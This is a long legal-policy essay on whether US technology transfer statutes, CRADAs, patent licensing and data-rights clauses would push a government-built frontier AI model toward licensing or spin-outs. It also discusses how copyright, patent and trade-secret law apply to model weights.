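# Technology transfer law and a government AGI project: would a state-built model be licensed or spun out?

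## Why does technology transfer law matter to a government AGI project?

Technology transfer is the movement of inventions, software and know-how from publicly funded research to outside users, usually companies. Under US statutes dating from 1980, federal agencies and the organisations they fund are supposed to get their research results into use, usually by licensing patents to private firms. Congress wrote these laws decades before anyone trained a large AI model, but they would still be in force if the government set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that could match people at most intellectual work.

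No government AGI project exists, so any account of how the statutes would treat one has to be inferred from their text and from comparable programmes. Some proposals for public control of frontier AI rest on the hope of escaping commercial pressure. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that if the two companies fail in the financial markets, Washington should take them over and run them much like national laboratories. Developers who distrusted Google and Meta founded both firms with promises to put humanity first, but Schneier and Sanders argue that market incentives turned them into ordinary corporations guarding investor value. Under public ownership, Congress would oversee the research, and no advertiser could pay to have a model promote its brand. Schneier and Sanders would also drop the pursuit of AGI, which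 they think fanciful. Others want a single government project so that AGI is built safely, but they too count on the state to relieve the pressure to sell.

Moving an AGI project into the national laboratories would not remove all commercial pressure, because the laboratories have worked under a legal policy of commercialisation since 1980. This pressure differs from the stock market's, since an agency has no shareholders and does not need sales to survive. But its laboratories have a mandate to find outside users for what they make, and a company that wanted a state-built model could cite that mandate when it asked for a licence.

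### The problem Congress thought it was solving

Before 1980 the government had no single rule about who owned the inventions it paid for. *Public Research and Private Development* (Eisenberg, 1996) traces the dispute to the Second World War. In 1947 the Attorney General recommended that the government take title to (own) nearly everything its employees and contractors invented, and let anyone use it. Opponents wanted contractors to hold title, with the government keeping only a licence for its own use. They argued that otherwise the best firms would not bid for federal work or invest in the results. In practice, the Atomic Energy Commission took title while the Defense Department generally left it with contractors, and by 1980 a Commerce Department official counted twenty-six inconsistent sets of rules across agencies.

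Reformers pointed out that federal agencies held about 28,000 patents and had licensed fewer than 5 per cent of them, according to *Technology Transfer* (1998), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Among the small number of patents that agencies had let companies keep, the rate was 25 to 30 per cent. The reformers' explanation was that no firm will pay to refine and test an invention, build a factory and find buyers if a rival can copy the successful product. On this view, exclusive rights gave firms the incentive to bring inventions to market.

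The statistic is weaker than it looks. Eisenberg points out that 17,632 of the 28,021 patents in the 1976 count came from the Defense Department, whose contractors could generally have kept title if they had wanted it. The government therefore held largely patents that those contractors had turned down, and it licensed only 282 of the Defense Department's patents. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which gave up title less readily, had licensed 75 of its 325, or 23 per cent. Licence counts also leave out firms that used government-owned inventions without a licence.

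Drug research offers better evidence for the reformers. In 1962 the National Institutes of Health began to require pharmaceutical companies to sign a patent agreement before they screened compounds made by its grantees. The agreement limited the companies' rights in whatever they discovered. Almost all of them refused and stopped screening, and the department did not relent until 1968. The episode makes a persuasive case for exclusive rights to inventions such as an untested compound, where most of the spending is still to come. Frontier models fit this pattern badly. Schneier and Sanders describe them as expensive to train and out of date within months, so much of the money is spent before there is anything to license. A licensee would still have to pay for computing and product work, but the case for rewarding it with exclusivity is weaker. The 1980 policy makes little allowance for such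 differences because, as Eisenberg stresses, it deliberately applies the same rules to all agencies and fields.

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, put the rival view to a Senate subcommittee. Rickover (1979), in *University and Small Business Patent Procedures Act*, argued that the public had paid for these inventions and that any citizen should therefore be free to use them. He observed that in private industry whoever pays for the work generally gets the patent, and that contractors reversed this principle only when the government was paying. He thought that good ideas tend to find users without a monopoly and that most patents are worth little. In more than thirty years he had never needed to give away patent rights to get his reactors developed and built. He also warned that a duty to promote patents would distract agencies from their main functions.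 Congress rejected his view, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that critics still fault the law for privatising the rewards of taxpayer-funded research.

Both camps in this quarrel wanted inventions to be used, though Rickover wanted everybody to have them and the reformers preferred a motivated company. In Eisenberg's history, neither side asks how to keep a result away from users, which is an important question for a dangerous technology. Applying Rickover's principle to a frontier model would mean giving it to anyone who wanted it, which could be much riskier than an exclusive licence to one careful firm.

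### The 1980 acts and the laboratories they reach

The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980 made technology transfer part of federal laboratories' work. Some laboratories had treated it as a by-product of publishing. The Bayh-Dole Act, also passed in 1980, let universities, other nonprofits and small businesses keep title to inventions they made with federal money. It also confirmed that agencies could license the patents they still held, exclusively if necessary. According to GAO (2026), Bayh-Dole was meant to give researchers an incentive to bring inventions to market so that the public could benefit.

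Later measures widened the policy. In 1983 President Reagan told agencies to treat large contractors in the same way as small ones, as far as other laws allowed. Two further steps, both set out in the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Federal Technology Transfer Legislation and Policy* (2026), matter more for an AI project:

- The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 allowed laboratories staffed by federal employees to sign cooperative research and development agreements, known as CRADAs. Under a CRADA a laboratory and an outside partner do research together and agree in advance who gets which rights in the results.
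- The National Competitiveness Technology Transfer Act of 1989 gave essentially the same power to government-owned laboratories that contractors run. It also gave the nuclear weapons laboratories a technology transfer mission, so the policy already extends to places where much of the work is secret.

Nor did Congress confine its attention to machines and chemicals. The purposes of Stevenson-Wydler, as amended, include better use of federally funded "inventions, software, and training technologies". (The last phrase has nothing to do with training AI; it means software for teaching federal employees.)

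The 1986 and 1989 acts follow a system-wide division between government-operated and contractor-operated laboratories. Researchers in a government-operated laboratory work for the government, while in a contractor-operated laboratory the government owns the site and an outside organisation, the operating contractor, employs the staff and runs the laboratory day to day. The agency still sets the research objectives and controls security, safety and spending. The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* traces this arrangement to a wish for the skill and experience of American industry. The contractor may be a university, another nonprofit or an industrial firm, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy*. The department's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) names Triad National Security as the operating contractor at Los Alamos,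 where the first atomic bombs were designed. Triad is made up of the Battelle Memorial Institute, the University of California and Texas A&M University.

The government operates most federal laboratories itself, according to an overview from Jefferson Lab, but contractors operate nearly all of the Energy Department's. Anderson, in *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory*, counts seventeen Energy Department laboratories, of which only his own, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, has a federal workforce. The statutory definition of a "Federal laboratory" covers both kinds.

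Staffing was one of the original reasons for bringing in contractors. Many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains. FFRDCs are a wider class of privately run research centres that includes the Energy Department's contractor-operated laboratories. Their share of federally funded research and development rose from 5 per cent in 1953 to 17 per cent in 2024 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). For a government AI project, Schneier and Sanders would bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service and let the dissatisfied leave. A government that needed to keep those researchers would have a strong reason to hire an operating contractor instead.

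### What there would be to own

The 1980 debate was about patents. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for about twenty years, in exchange for publishing how the invention works. Copyright arises automatically in original expression, including program code, and restricts copying the expression but not using the idea behind it. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors lack it. The law protects it only while its holder takes reasonable care to keep it confidential, so publishing it, as a patent requires, ends the protection.

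A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI systems of its day, involves several things that these bodies of law treat differently. Its core is the weights, the numbers learned in training that let the model run. They are computer files, and anyone who copies them and has enough hardware can run the model. Building and running it also requires code and the training data. The training methods include the choice of design, the mixture of data, the order of the steps, and much trial and error that researchers may never write down. Finally, the model produces outputs, which could include programs, designs or scientific findings with commercial value of their own.

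The parts of a model, including its weights and the methods used to build it, can be transferred separately. A laboratory could publish its methods but keep the weights secret. A researcher could resign and remember the methods without taking any files. An agency that wanted to control "the model" would have to decide which parts it meant, and a licence would have to specify them.

### Forms a state project could take

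The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats nationalisation as a continuum, with the seizure of companies at the far end. The practical questions are who has custody of a model, who may release it and who controls access. The article predicts that American AI companies will stay in private hands but operate more and more like regulated strategic infrastructure. A state AI project, meaning a government-led effort to build frontier AI regardless of who employs the staff, could therefore take several forms.

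The simplest form of government AGI project is a government-operated laboratory, where federal employees train the model on federal computers. In a contractor-operated laboratory, a contractor would run the same computers, as at Los Alamos. An agency could also leave the work inside existing companies and pay for it by contract, adding classified development and secure facilities as the models grew more sensitive. The Cairo Review places that degree of integration a stage or two beyond where the United States already is. This form would do the least to remove commercial pressure, since the companies would keep their investors and other customers.

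A public-private consortium would pool data, computing and staff from laboratories, companies and universities. According to FedScoop's *national laboratories* page, the Energy Department has requested information on a similar consortium, which would feed scientific data from the laboratories into "self-improving" models and give other partners access. The department also leads the Genesis Mission, a national programme launched in November 2025 to build AI models and a shared platform for science.

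Mixtures are possible too. Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two, with a research arm managed like a national laboratory and data centres run like local water or power utilities.

### Kinds of release

"Releasing" a model can mean quite different things, and they differ most in whether the project could change its mind.

| Kind of release | What outsiders receive | Who holds the weights | Can the project reverse it? |
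|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Answers from a model on computers the project controls | The project | Yes, by closing accounts |
| Licensed weights | A copy of the files, on contract terms | The project and each licensee | Only if every licensee deletes its copies |
| Open weights | Files that anyone may download | Anyone | No |
| Spin-out company | A new firm with staff or technology from the project | Depends on what the firm licenses | Partly, through the licence |

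Hosted access leaves the most control with the developer. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software, and in June 2026 the government had the company temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, a version meant for the public. The Cairo Review uses both episodes to show that authority over release is still unsettled. They also show that a developer can cut off hosted customers, because those customers never held the weights. Licensed weights stay secret only if every licensee protects them, and open weights are already public.

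Proposals for public AI often don't make these differences clear. Schneier and Sanders hope that democratic oversight would make the most important models "open", which might mean that people could download the weights or only that the public could scrutinise the models. The utility-style data centres they propose would provide hosted access.

A spin-out is a new company formed around technology or staff from a laboratory or agency. It might obtain a licence to the model's weights, but it could also start without any of the project's files if enough of the people who knew how to train the model left together. Either way, it would probably need money from outside investors, who would expect a return.

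## What do the laws require, and what do they only permit?

Whether a company could insist on a licence to a state-built model depends largely on whether the statute says "shall" or "may". In a federal statute, "shall" normally imposes a duty, while "may" gives officials a power they can leave unused. Other provisions reward people for transferring technology without ordering any particular transfer. Most of these rules concern inventions, and whether model weights count as inventions is a separate question. This section assumes that the rules cover at least some part of a model, such as a patentable training method.

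### What every federal laboratory has to do

The central provision of the Stevenson-Wydler Act is section 3710 in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, which Congress last amended in 2007. It gives the federal government a "continuing responsibility" to ensure full use of the research it has paid for, but the government only "shall strive where appropriate" to transfer technology to state and local governments and the private sector. An agency therefore only has to try, and only where a transfer would be appropriate. Section 3710 does not define "appropriate" or give any company a right to demand a particular technology.

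Congress set firmer requirements for administration. Every federal laboratory must have a technology transfer office, officially called an Office of Research and Technology Applications. A laboratory with 200 or more full-time scientific, engineering and related technical posts must assign at least one full-time post to this work. The parent agency must provide "sufficient funding". Until 1989 the law required at least 0.5 per cent of the agency's research and development budget, unless the agency head waived the minimum. Agencies and their laboratories now agree on the amount.

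The office has some discretion too. Before 1986 it had to assess possible uses for every project with good prospects in state or local government or in industry. Now it must do so only for "selected" projects that the laboratory thinks may have commercial applications, so a laboratory could leave an AI model out of its assessments and still comply. The office must also publicise federally owned products and processes that outsiders might use. It might therefore have to tell companies that an unclassified model existed, but that would not give them a licence to it.

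Some of the duties involve rewarding staff for technology transfer. Laboratory directors must ensure that job descriptions, promotions and appraisals give credit for it. Under a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code, an agency that spends more than $50 million a year on research in its government-operated laboratories must also run a cash awards programme. The awards cover inventions and software with commercial value as well as contributions to the agency's own mission, so a researcher could win one for a model that the agency kept for its own use. Inventors also receive a share of any royalties.

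Each agency reports annually to the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending for the President. The agency must give the number of its patent applications, patents and income-earning licences, and state how long each of those licences took to issue. None of the required figures covers technologies that the agency had good reason to hold back, so a laboratory's success in guarding a dangerous model would not appear in them. The agency may, however, add any discussion it thinks relevant.

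An agency must let a federal employee take title to an invention if the agency has the right to own it but does not intend to patent it or otherwise promote its commercial use. The government then keeps only a free licence for its own use. Under this provision, reprinted in the Federal Laboratory Consortium's compilation, a government-operated AI laboratory that shelved a new training method might have to let the inventor patent it. The agency could keep its rights by filing for the patent itself. Secrecy rules would still bind an employee who took title, and the provision does not cover an operating contractor's staff.

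### How much the mission qualifier leaves to the agency

Section 3710 makes technology transfer a responsibility of every laboratory scientist and engineer, but only "consistent with mission responsibilities". Since the agency decides what each laboratory is for, it largely controls what this phrase means in practice. If it told an AI laboratory to build advanced models and keep their weights secure, staff could decline to help a company obtain the weights because helping would conflict with their mission. If it told the same laboratory to speed up American science and industry, the phrase would hardly keep them from helping.

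A federal laboratory must also follow its parent agency's policies when it transfers technology. President Reagan's Executive Order 12591 of 1987 directed agencies to help move research into the marketplace, but it also lets an agency head exclude any technology whose transfer would harm national security.

Contractor-operated laboratories are in a different position because the 1989 act requires agencies to make technology transfer a mission of each one, according to *General*, an Energy Department procurement rule. A companion rule, *Contract clause*, requires the department's contracting officers to include a standard clause in every new or extended operating contract for a laboratory or weapons plant. An operating contractor therefore cannot treat technology transfer as outside the laboratory's mission.

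That standard clause, *Technology transfer mission* (2024), has the strongest wording in this area of law. Under it, the contractor is "fully expected" to use every available mechanism, including licences, CRADAs, consulting and staff exchanges. The contracting officer, the federal official in charge of the contract, appraises the results each year. The contractor must also advertise technologies "suited for transfer", although it could argue that a particular model was unsuitable.

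Security can take priority even here. The clause refers to a statutory principle that CRADAs must advance the laboratory's programmes, including any national security mission. The contractor needs the contracting officer's approval before transferring technology that is classified or that the Atomic Energy Act treats as sensitive. The department then considers whether commercialisation would strengthen or weaken US security. An unclassified general-purpose model might not trigger this check, since the Atomic Energy Act category concerns nuclear information. An agency that hired an operating contractor to escape federal pay limits would therefore take on a stronger duty to pursue technology transfer. It might also have to classify the model to be sure of a security review.

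### The Bayh-Dole sequence for funding recipients

The Bayh-Dole Act applies when the government pays someone else to do research under a contract, grant or cooperative agreement. It covers "subject inventions", meaning inventions that the recipient conceived or first made to work in the funded project. If a university or company invented a training method with federal money, it would go through four steps:

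1. The inventor reports the invention in writing to the employer's patent staff, and the employer then has two months to disclose it to the funding agency. The statute itself requires only disclosure within "a reasonable time"; the two-month limit comes from the standard patent clause in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.
2. Within two years of that disclosure, the recipient tells the agency in writing whether it will elect title, which means keeping ownership. The agency can shorten this period if publication or sale has already started the one-year countdown for filing a US patent application.
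3. A recipient that elects title must apply for a patent, typically within a year. According to GAO, it can start with a provisional application, a cheap placeholder that secures an early filing date, and then has ten months to file a full one.
4. The agency can require periodic reports on how the recipient or its licensees are using the invention, or trying to get it used.

If the recipient misses one of the first three deadlines, the government may take title, but it does not have to. The recipient may also decline title. GAO examined inventions disclosed to thirty agencies between fiscal years 2020 and 2024 and found that recipients had elected title to about 56 per cent, declined it for 21 per cent and were still considering 18 per cent. Recipients most often declined because the invention had little commercial potential.

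GAO describes recipients as also agreeing to try to commercialise their patented inventions. The terms that the statute requires in every funding agreement include disclosure, patent filing and reports on use, but no separate promise to bring the invention to market. The pressure to commercialise comes mainly from march-in rights, which let the agency make an owner license the invention to others on several grounds, including that the owner has not taken effective steps to put it to use. A recipient that patented a training method and then did nothing with it would risk losing control over who used it.

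The owner must give the government a government-use licence, which is a free and permanent right to use the invention or have others use it on the government's behalf. An agency could therefore hire a second company to train a government model with the patented method, without paying the owner. The licence covers only the invention and does not oblige the owner to hand over code, data or weights.

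A small business or nonprofit that owns a subject invention may not grant anyone an exclusive right to use or sell it in the United States unless the licensee agrees to make the resulting products substantially in the country. The agency can waive this requirement if the owner has tried and failed to find such a licensee, or if domestic manufacture is not commercially feasible. Non-exclusive licences are exempt. The rule was clearly written for physical goods, and it is hard to say where a company "manufactures" a model that customers reach over the internet. The Energy Department's clause on choosing CRADA partners fits models better. It requires contractors to prefer US business units that agree to have the technology "manufactured or practiced" substantially in the United States, and running a model in an American data centre could count as practising the technology there.

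### When the agency owns the patent

Section 207 of the patent statute permits but does not require an agency to license its own patents, with or without royalties, on terms the agency considers to be in the public interest. The agency can therefore turn an applicant down.

Section 209 makes exclusive licences harder to grant. The agency must find that exclusivity is a "reasonable and necessary incentive" to attract the investment needed to bring the invention into use, or to otherwise promote its use. The licence must be no more exclusive than that purpose requires and must not be likely to reduce competition substantially. The applicant must commit to putting the invention to use within a reasonable time. The agency must normally give 15 days' public notice and consider any comments. Small firms that are at least as likely as other applicants to succeed get first preference.

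A company that wanted exclusive rights to the patents behind a finished government model would have trouble meeting the incentive test, since several firms might be willing to build products on the model without exclusivity. The agency could more easily license many companies, which is good for competition but bad for secrecy if each licensee also needs the weights. The statute limits exclusivity to guard against monopoly, and its test does not mention security.

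The mandatory terms have a similar gap, because they do not make poor cybersecurity or dangerous use grounds for termination. Every licence must allow the agency to terminate it if the licensee fails to put the invention to use, breaks a promise to manufacture in the United States or violates antitrust law in connection with the licence. The agency must also be able to end it where federal regulations on public use require this. Section 209 lets an agency add any terms it considers appropriate, so its lawyers could include cybersecurity and dangerous use if they thought to do so.

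### A CRADA, step by step

Under section 3710a of the U.S. Code, an agency "may permit" its laboratory directors to sign CRADAs, so no company is entitled to one.

At a contractor-operated laboratory, the process usually starts with a joint work statement, a proposal that describes the research and assigns rights and responsibilities. Under *Technology transfer mission*, the laboratory must add an assessment of how the work would affect its existing programmes and identify related intellectual property that it knows the government owns. It must also show that it gave other companies a fair opportunity, but it does not have to advertise widely when the opportunity arises from a specific outside proposal. An AI company that approached the laboratory with its own plan might therefore face no competition.

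The director must give small businesses "special consideration" and prefer US business units that agree to manufacture the resulting products substantially in the United States. If a foreign company or government controls the applicant, the director must consider whether the foreign government lets American organisations make similar agreements. The director makes the final selection and could still choose a large American AI developer over a small one, since these are preferences.

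The agency then has a chance to intervene, under rules that depend on who operates the laboratory. At a government-operated laboratory, the agency can reserve 30 days in which to reject the agreement or require changes. Otherwise the director can go ahead. A contractor-operated laboratory must submit the agreement and wait for approval, unless the agency has waived the requirement, and the agency is supposed to decide within 30 days. That is a short time in which to judge the risks of a new kind of AI research. In both cases, officials must explain in writing why they rejected or altered an agreement, but not why they approved one.

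Each side can contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property. The partner can also contribute money, but the government cannot pay the partner. A laboratory could still give an AI company substantial support by providing supercomputer time, because computing is one of the largest costs of training a model.

The most important commitment is that the laboratory "shall ensure" that the partner has the option of an exclusive licence to inventions that laboratory employees make under the agreement, alone or with the partner. The licence covers a field of use agreed beforehand, such as drug discovery or chip design. If there are several partners, they can share the equivalent rights. The laboratory may go further and transfer ownership of these inventions. It must let the partner keep title to anything that the partner's employees invent alone, normally in return for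 a government-use licence. The government can force the holder of an exclusive licence to share it, but only in exceptional circumstances.

A CRADA therefore turns a permission into a duty. The agency can refuse the arrangement or confine it to a narrow field before signing, but afterwards the partner has a right to an exclusive licence to inventions that nobody has yet made. Researchers on an AGI project may not know in advance what a training run will produce, so a broadly worded CRADA could give away rights that the agency would later have preferred to keep. Outsiders would also have less opportunity to object, because the 15-day public notice that normally precedes an exclusive licence does not apply to CRADA inventions.

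CRADAs allow some secrecy. The laboratory or agency can protect commercially valuable results from disclosure for up to five years. Since 2021, an agency has been able to authorise up to 30 years in total for information, including nuclear technology, that by its nature could need longer protection to reach the market. This protection is meant to preserve the results' commercial value, so it does not replace controls on a model that should not reach the market at all.

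Congress can also exempt a programme from the CRADA system, as it did when it excluded the naval nuclear propulsion programme's facilities from the definition of "laboratory" in section 3710a. It could do the same for a government AGI project with one sentence of legislation, but the other transfer statutes would still apply.

### Licences, sponsored work and staff who found companies

A company that wants something the laboratory has already made can ask for an ordinary patent or software licence, which, unlike a CRADA, involves no joint research. An agency licenses its own patents under sections 207 to 209, while an operating contractor licenses the intellectual property that it owns or controls. The Energy Department's clause defines intellectual property to include data and copyrights as well as patents, so contractors can license software. They must advertise exclusive licensing opportunities,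 and they need approval to grant a licence to a corporate affiliate.

Alternatively, an outside sponsor can pay the laboratory to do research under what the Energy Department calls a Strategic Partnership Project. The sponsor reimburses the full cost, and the work must not interfere with the department's own programmes. Under a related contract, an Agreement for Commercializing Technology, the operating contractor does the sponsored research at its own risk. The department has standing waivers that can give these sponsors patent rights, though a contractor can request an exception if another arrangement would be fairer or do more for the domestic economy. If a prospective CRADA partner intends to pay substantially the full cost, the laboratory must tell it about these alternatives.

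An AI company could use sponsored work to have government researchers adapt or test its model, and still keep the resulting inventions. The waivers cover only inventions made during the sponsored work, so the company would need a separate licence for anything older, including a model the laboratory had already built with public money.

Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a laboratory may let current or former employees help commercialise inventions they made while working for the government, within the agency's rules of conduct. If a laboratory offers entrepreneurial leave, a researcher can found a company with the option of returning, but the leave does not itself give the company any right to the laboratory's patents or files. At an Energy Department contractor-operated laboratory, the contracting officer must approve any exclusive licence or transfer of ownership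 to someone who works there or did so in the previous two years, or to a company in which that person is a principal. The rule does not mention non-exclusive licences. Employees also generally may not play a substantial part in negotiating a CRADA with a company in which they have a financial interest.

These rules are meant to prevent self-dealing, whether or not the technology is dangerous. They do little about the know-how a departing researcher takes with them.

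### Duties, permissions and incentives

The table sorts the main provisions by legal force. Some fall into two categories, because a duty on a manager can also be an incentive for staff.

| Provision | Who must or may act | What the provision involves | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| General transfer policy | Federal government | Trying to transfer technology "where appropriate" | Duty, with wide discretion |
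| Staff responsibility | Laboratory scientists and engineers | Pursuing transfer when consistent with the mission | Qualified duty |
| Transfer office and annual report | Laboratories and agencies | Staffing and funding the office; reporting results | Duty |
| Appraisals and cash awards | Directors and agencies | Giving staff credit or money for their contributions | Duty for managers, incentive for staff |
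| Shelved employee inventions | Agencies | Letting the inventor take title | Duty |
| Transfer mission in operating contracts | Operating contractors | Using the available channels; facing annual appraisal | Duty and incentive |
| Disclosure of subject inventions | Funding recipients | Telling the agency within two months | Duty |
| Election of title | Funding recipients | Keeping or declining ownership | Permission |
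| Patent filing and reports on use | Recipients that elect title | Applying for a patent; reporting when the agency requires it | Duty |
| US manufacture | Small-business and nonprofit owners | Requiring it in exclusive US licences | Duty, which the agency can waive |
| Licences to agency patents | Agencies | Granting licences, with extra tests for exclusive ones | Permission |
| Signing a CRADA | Agencies and directors | Agreeing to joint research | Permission |
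| CRADA partner's licence option | Laboratories that have signed | Offering exclusive rights in an agreed field | Duty |
| Sponsored work and staff ventures | Laboratories | Accepting outside money; letting staff commercialise inventions | Permission |

### Is "mandate" the right word?

A federal laboratory must run a technology transfer programme, but it can refuse to license a particular model. A director who closed the transfer office because AI was too dangerous to share would be breaking the law, even if the fear was justified. But neither Stevenson-Wydler nor Bayh-Dole obliges a laboratory to give a company a model merely because the company asks for it and could make money from it. The laboratory would have such an obligation only if it had already promised rights to the model in a CRADA or some other agreement.

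The laws come closest to requiring transfer at a contractor-operated laboratory, where the contractor has agreed to pursue it and the agency grades the results every year. A contractor that held back its most valuable product would want the agency's written support, preferably in the laboratory's mission statement. The agency would need to give that support before the first CRADA was signed, while refusing a partner was still only a matter of policy.

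## Do laws written for inventions reach model weights, code and data?

Most of the duties in the 1980 statutes apply to inventions. The Bayh-Dole Act defines an invention as a discovery that "is or may be patentable" or that patent law protects in some other way, and Stevenson-Wydler's definition is much the same. Some of what goes into a frontier model fits this definition, but the model's weights probably do not. A laboratory could therefore report and license every patentable idea behind a model without giving anyone the model itself.

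The Stevenson-Wydler Act's general policy of trying to transfer technology plausibly covers model weights, but the rules on electing title, exclusive licences and march-in rights apply only to inventions.

### Training methods and architectures

A new way of training a model is a process, one of the categories that patent law covers. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, adds that a system or method embodying a model's architecture may be patentable. Copyright probably does not protect the overall design, which is an idea, but it may protect the code, configuration files and documentation in which engineers set it out.

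In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data does not make a method patentable. A method that improves training itself has a better chance, and a frontier project would presumably produce several. If a funding recipient's staff invented one, the Bayh-Dole sequence of disclosure, election and filing would apply in full. A company that licensed the resulting patent would be allowed to train its own model with the method, but it would still need the data, the computing power and people who knew how to make the method work.

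### Can anyone hold copyright in weights?

According to the Chambers guide, model weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright because training generates them, rather than a human author. A separate patent on the weights is also doubtful, according to the guide, because bare numbers do not fall into any patentable category.

One could argue that copyright protects model weights. The Copyright Act protects computer programs, which it defines as instructions used "directly or indirectly" in a computer to bring about a result, and weights largely determine what the computer produces. Engineers also choose the architecture, select the data and adjust the training over many months. But they do not choose any of the individual numbers and could not predict them, so their decisions look more like setting up a machine than writing a text.

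The nearest precedent for copyright in model weights concerns AI outputs. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which left in place the rule that a work generated purely by AI gets no copyright (R&D World, *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know*). Work that a person makes with AI's help can still qualify. An optimisation procedure computes weights, so they are not quite the same as an AI-generated picture, and whether copyright covers them remains unsettled. A project would be unwise to rely on copyright to control its model.

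Without copyright, a licence to weights is mainly a contract, which binds only the people who agree to it. A licensee that posted the files online would breach it, but a stranger who downloaded them would not.

### Models trained by federal employees

Section 105 of the Copyright Act rules out US copyright in works that federal employees prepare as part of their official duties. Congress has made narrow exceptions, such as for some teaching staff at military academies, but none covers a government AI laboratory. If federal staff trained a model at a government-operated laboratory, the agency would have no US copyright in their code or documentation. It would also have none in the weights, however the wider dispute over copyright in weights is resolved.

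The agency still does not have to publish anything. It can keep an uncopyrighted file on a guarded server and require anyone who wants a copy to sign an agreement first. But if a copy leaks, the agency has no copyright claim against outsiders. It would also have trouble enforcing an open-source licence that barred certain uses, because such licences normally depend on copyright.

The copyright bar does not apply to an operating contractor's staff, who are not federal employees. The contractor can claim copyright in their code if its contract allows. The government can also hold copyrights that someone else transfers to it. Whether the laboratory is run by the government or a contractor therefore affects which legal tools exist for controlling the code.

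### Trade secrets and know-how

Trade secret law suits weights much better than patent or copyright law, because it requires no human author. A company that keeps valuable weights on restricted servers can usually qualify. Unlike a contract, trade secret protection also covers outsiders who acquire a copy knowing it was stolen. The protection ends once the files become widely available.

Neither 1980 act makes a funding recipient hand over its trade secrets. A federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1905, forbids government employees to disclose trade secrets and other confidential business information that they learn through their work, unless the law authorises it. That statute mainly protects companies that share secrets with an agency, so an agency holding its own model would rely more on classification, export controls and employees' secrecy obligations.

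Unwritten know-how is the hardest part to regulate. The transfer statutes encourage laboratories to share it through consulting and staff exchanges, but they do not create a title to it that a company could demand or an agency could withhold.

### What the data-rights clauses add

Because the statutes barely address weights, the funding agreement usually determines who may use them. Federal contracts define "data" as recorded information in any form, which includes a file of weights. Under the standard civilian clause, the government gets unlimited rights in data first produced under the contract, so it can use and publish the data and let others do the same. A contractor can restrict the use of data and software it developed at private expense. Defense Department clauses add a middle category for work with mixed funding. The government can share this material for its own purposes but not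 for commercial ones, usually for five years.

These clauses treat software differently from other technical data, and model weights do not clearly fit either category, since they are not written instructions but a program cannot do its job without them. The agency could also have broad rights in the weights without ever receiving a copy, unless the contract lists them as something the company must deliver.

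Contracts have begun to deal with weights by name. A July 2026 clause in Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026), the operating contract for a physics laboratory in Illinois, covers awards under the Genesis Mission and includes weights among the "AI Artifacts" whose rights the partners must divide. In projects that use its proprietary terms:

- The recipient can restrict data that it developed at private expense outside the project. The government may use such data internally and show them to certain contractors and research institutions, but it needs permission to disclose them more widely.
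- The recipient can mark "Curated Data and Model Data" from the project as protected, usually for up to five years. When that period ends, the government gets unlimited rights.
- The government gets unlimited rights at once in anything delivered without an authorised marking. If it thinks a marking is improper, it must give the recipient at least 30 days to correct it.

The contract for Brookhaven National Laboratory contains a similar clause. Under terms like these, a company that forgot to mark a model file could lose much of its control over the model. The government would have unlimited rights, which would allow it to release the weights but not require it to.

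### Software and secrecy under a CRADA

A partner's guaranteed option on an exclusive licence covers inventions, so it does not automatically extend to unpatentable code or weights. But Section 3710a lets laboratories contribute and license "other intellectual property", and the parties can agree in advance on who gets the software. A company negotiating a CRADA to develop a model therefore has strong reason to ask for the weights explicitly.

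The statute treats confidential information according to its origin. The laboratory may not disclose a trade secret that the partner brings in, and the statute sets no time limit on this ban. If the joint research produces information that would have been a trade secret had it come from the partner, the laboratory may protect it, including from freedom-of-information requests, for the limited periods the statute allows. Fermilab's clause protects model data under the same provision.

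A model that government employees trained without a partner would not normally qualify. A government-operated laboratory that wanted to keep an unclassified model confidential might therefore have a reason to bring in a company, even though the company would then acquire rights in any resulting inventions.

### Rules that push agency code and models toward sharing

Separate rules on government software are mainly meant to promote reuse within the government, but they come closer than the 1980 acts to requiring the transfer of a model. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires agencies to share custom-developed code across the federal government, "including models and model weights", when an AI application is in active use. Where practicable, agencies must also release AI code to the public as open-source software. The public-release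 provision does not mention weights again, but the sharing provision already counts them as code. The White House's list of OMB memoranda showed no replacement for this one as of late June 2026.

The memorandum's exceptions are broad. An agency can hold code back if a law or contract restricts sharing, including intellectual property, export-control and classification rules, or if sharing would create an "identifiable risk" to national security, privacy, public safety, the agency's mission or the security of its systems. An agency that thought its model could help someone carry out a cyberattack could easily invoke one of these exceptions.

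The memorandum might not apply to an AGI project. It excludes AI that forms part of a national security system and the use of AI in basic or applied research, unless the research aims to develop a particular application for an agency. A general model might therefore not be covered until an agency deployed it. OMB adds that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a company could not use it to demand the weights.

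The *Source Code Harmonization and Reuse in Information Technology Act* (SHARE IT Act, 2024) has the force of statute but applies less clearly to model weights. It covers code that federal employees write on duty and code that contractors produce for an agency, but not commercial software or throwaway experiments. Agencies must store this code in a public or private repository, give federal employees access to it, and publish metadata describing it. JD Supra's *SHARE IT Act Requires Agencies to Share Custom-Developed Source Code* notes that agencies can choose between public and private storage.

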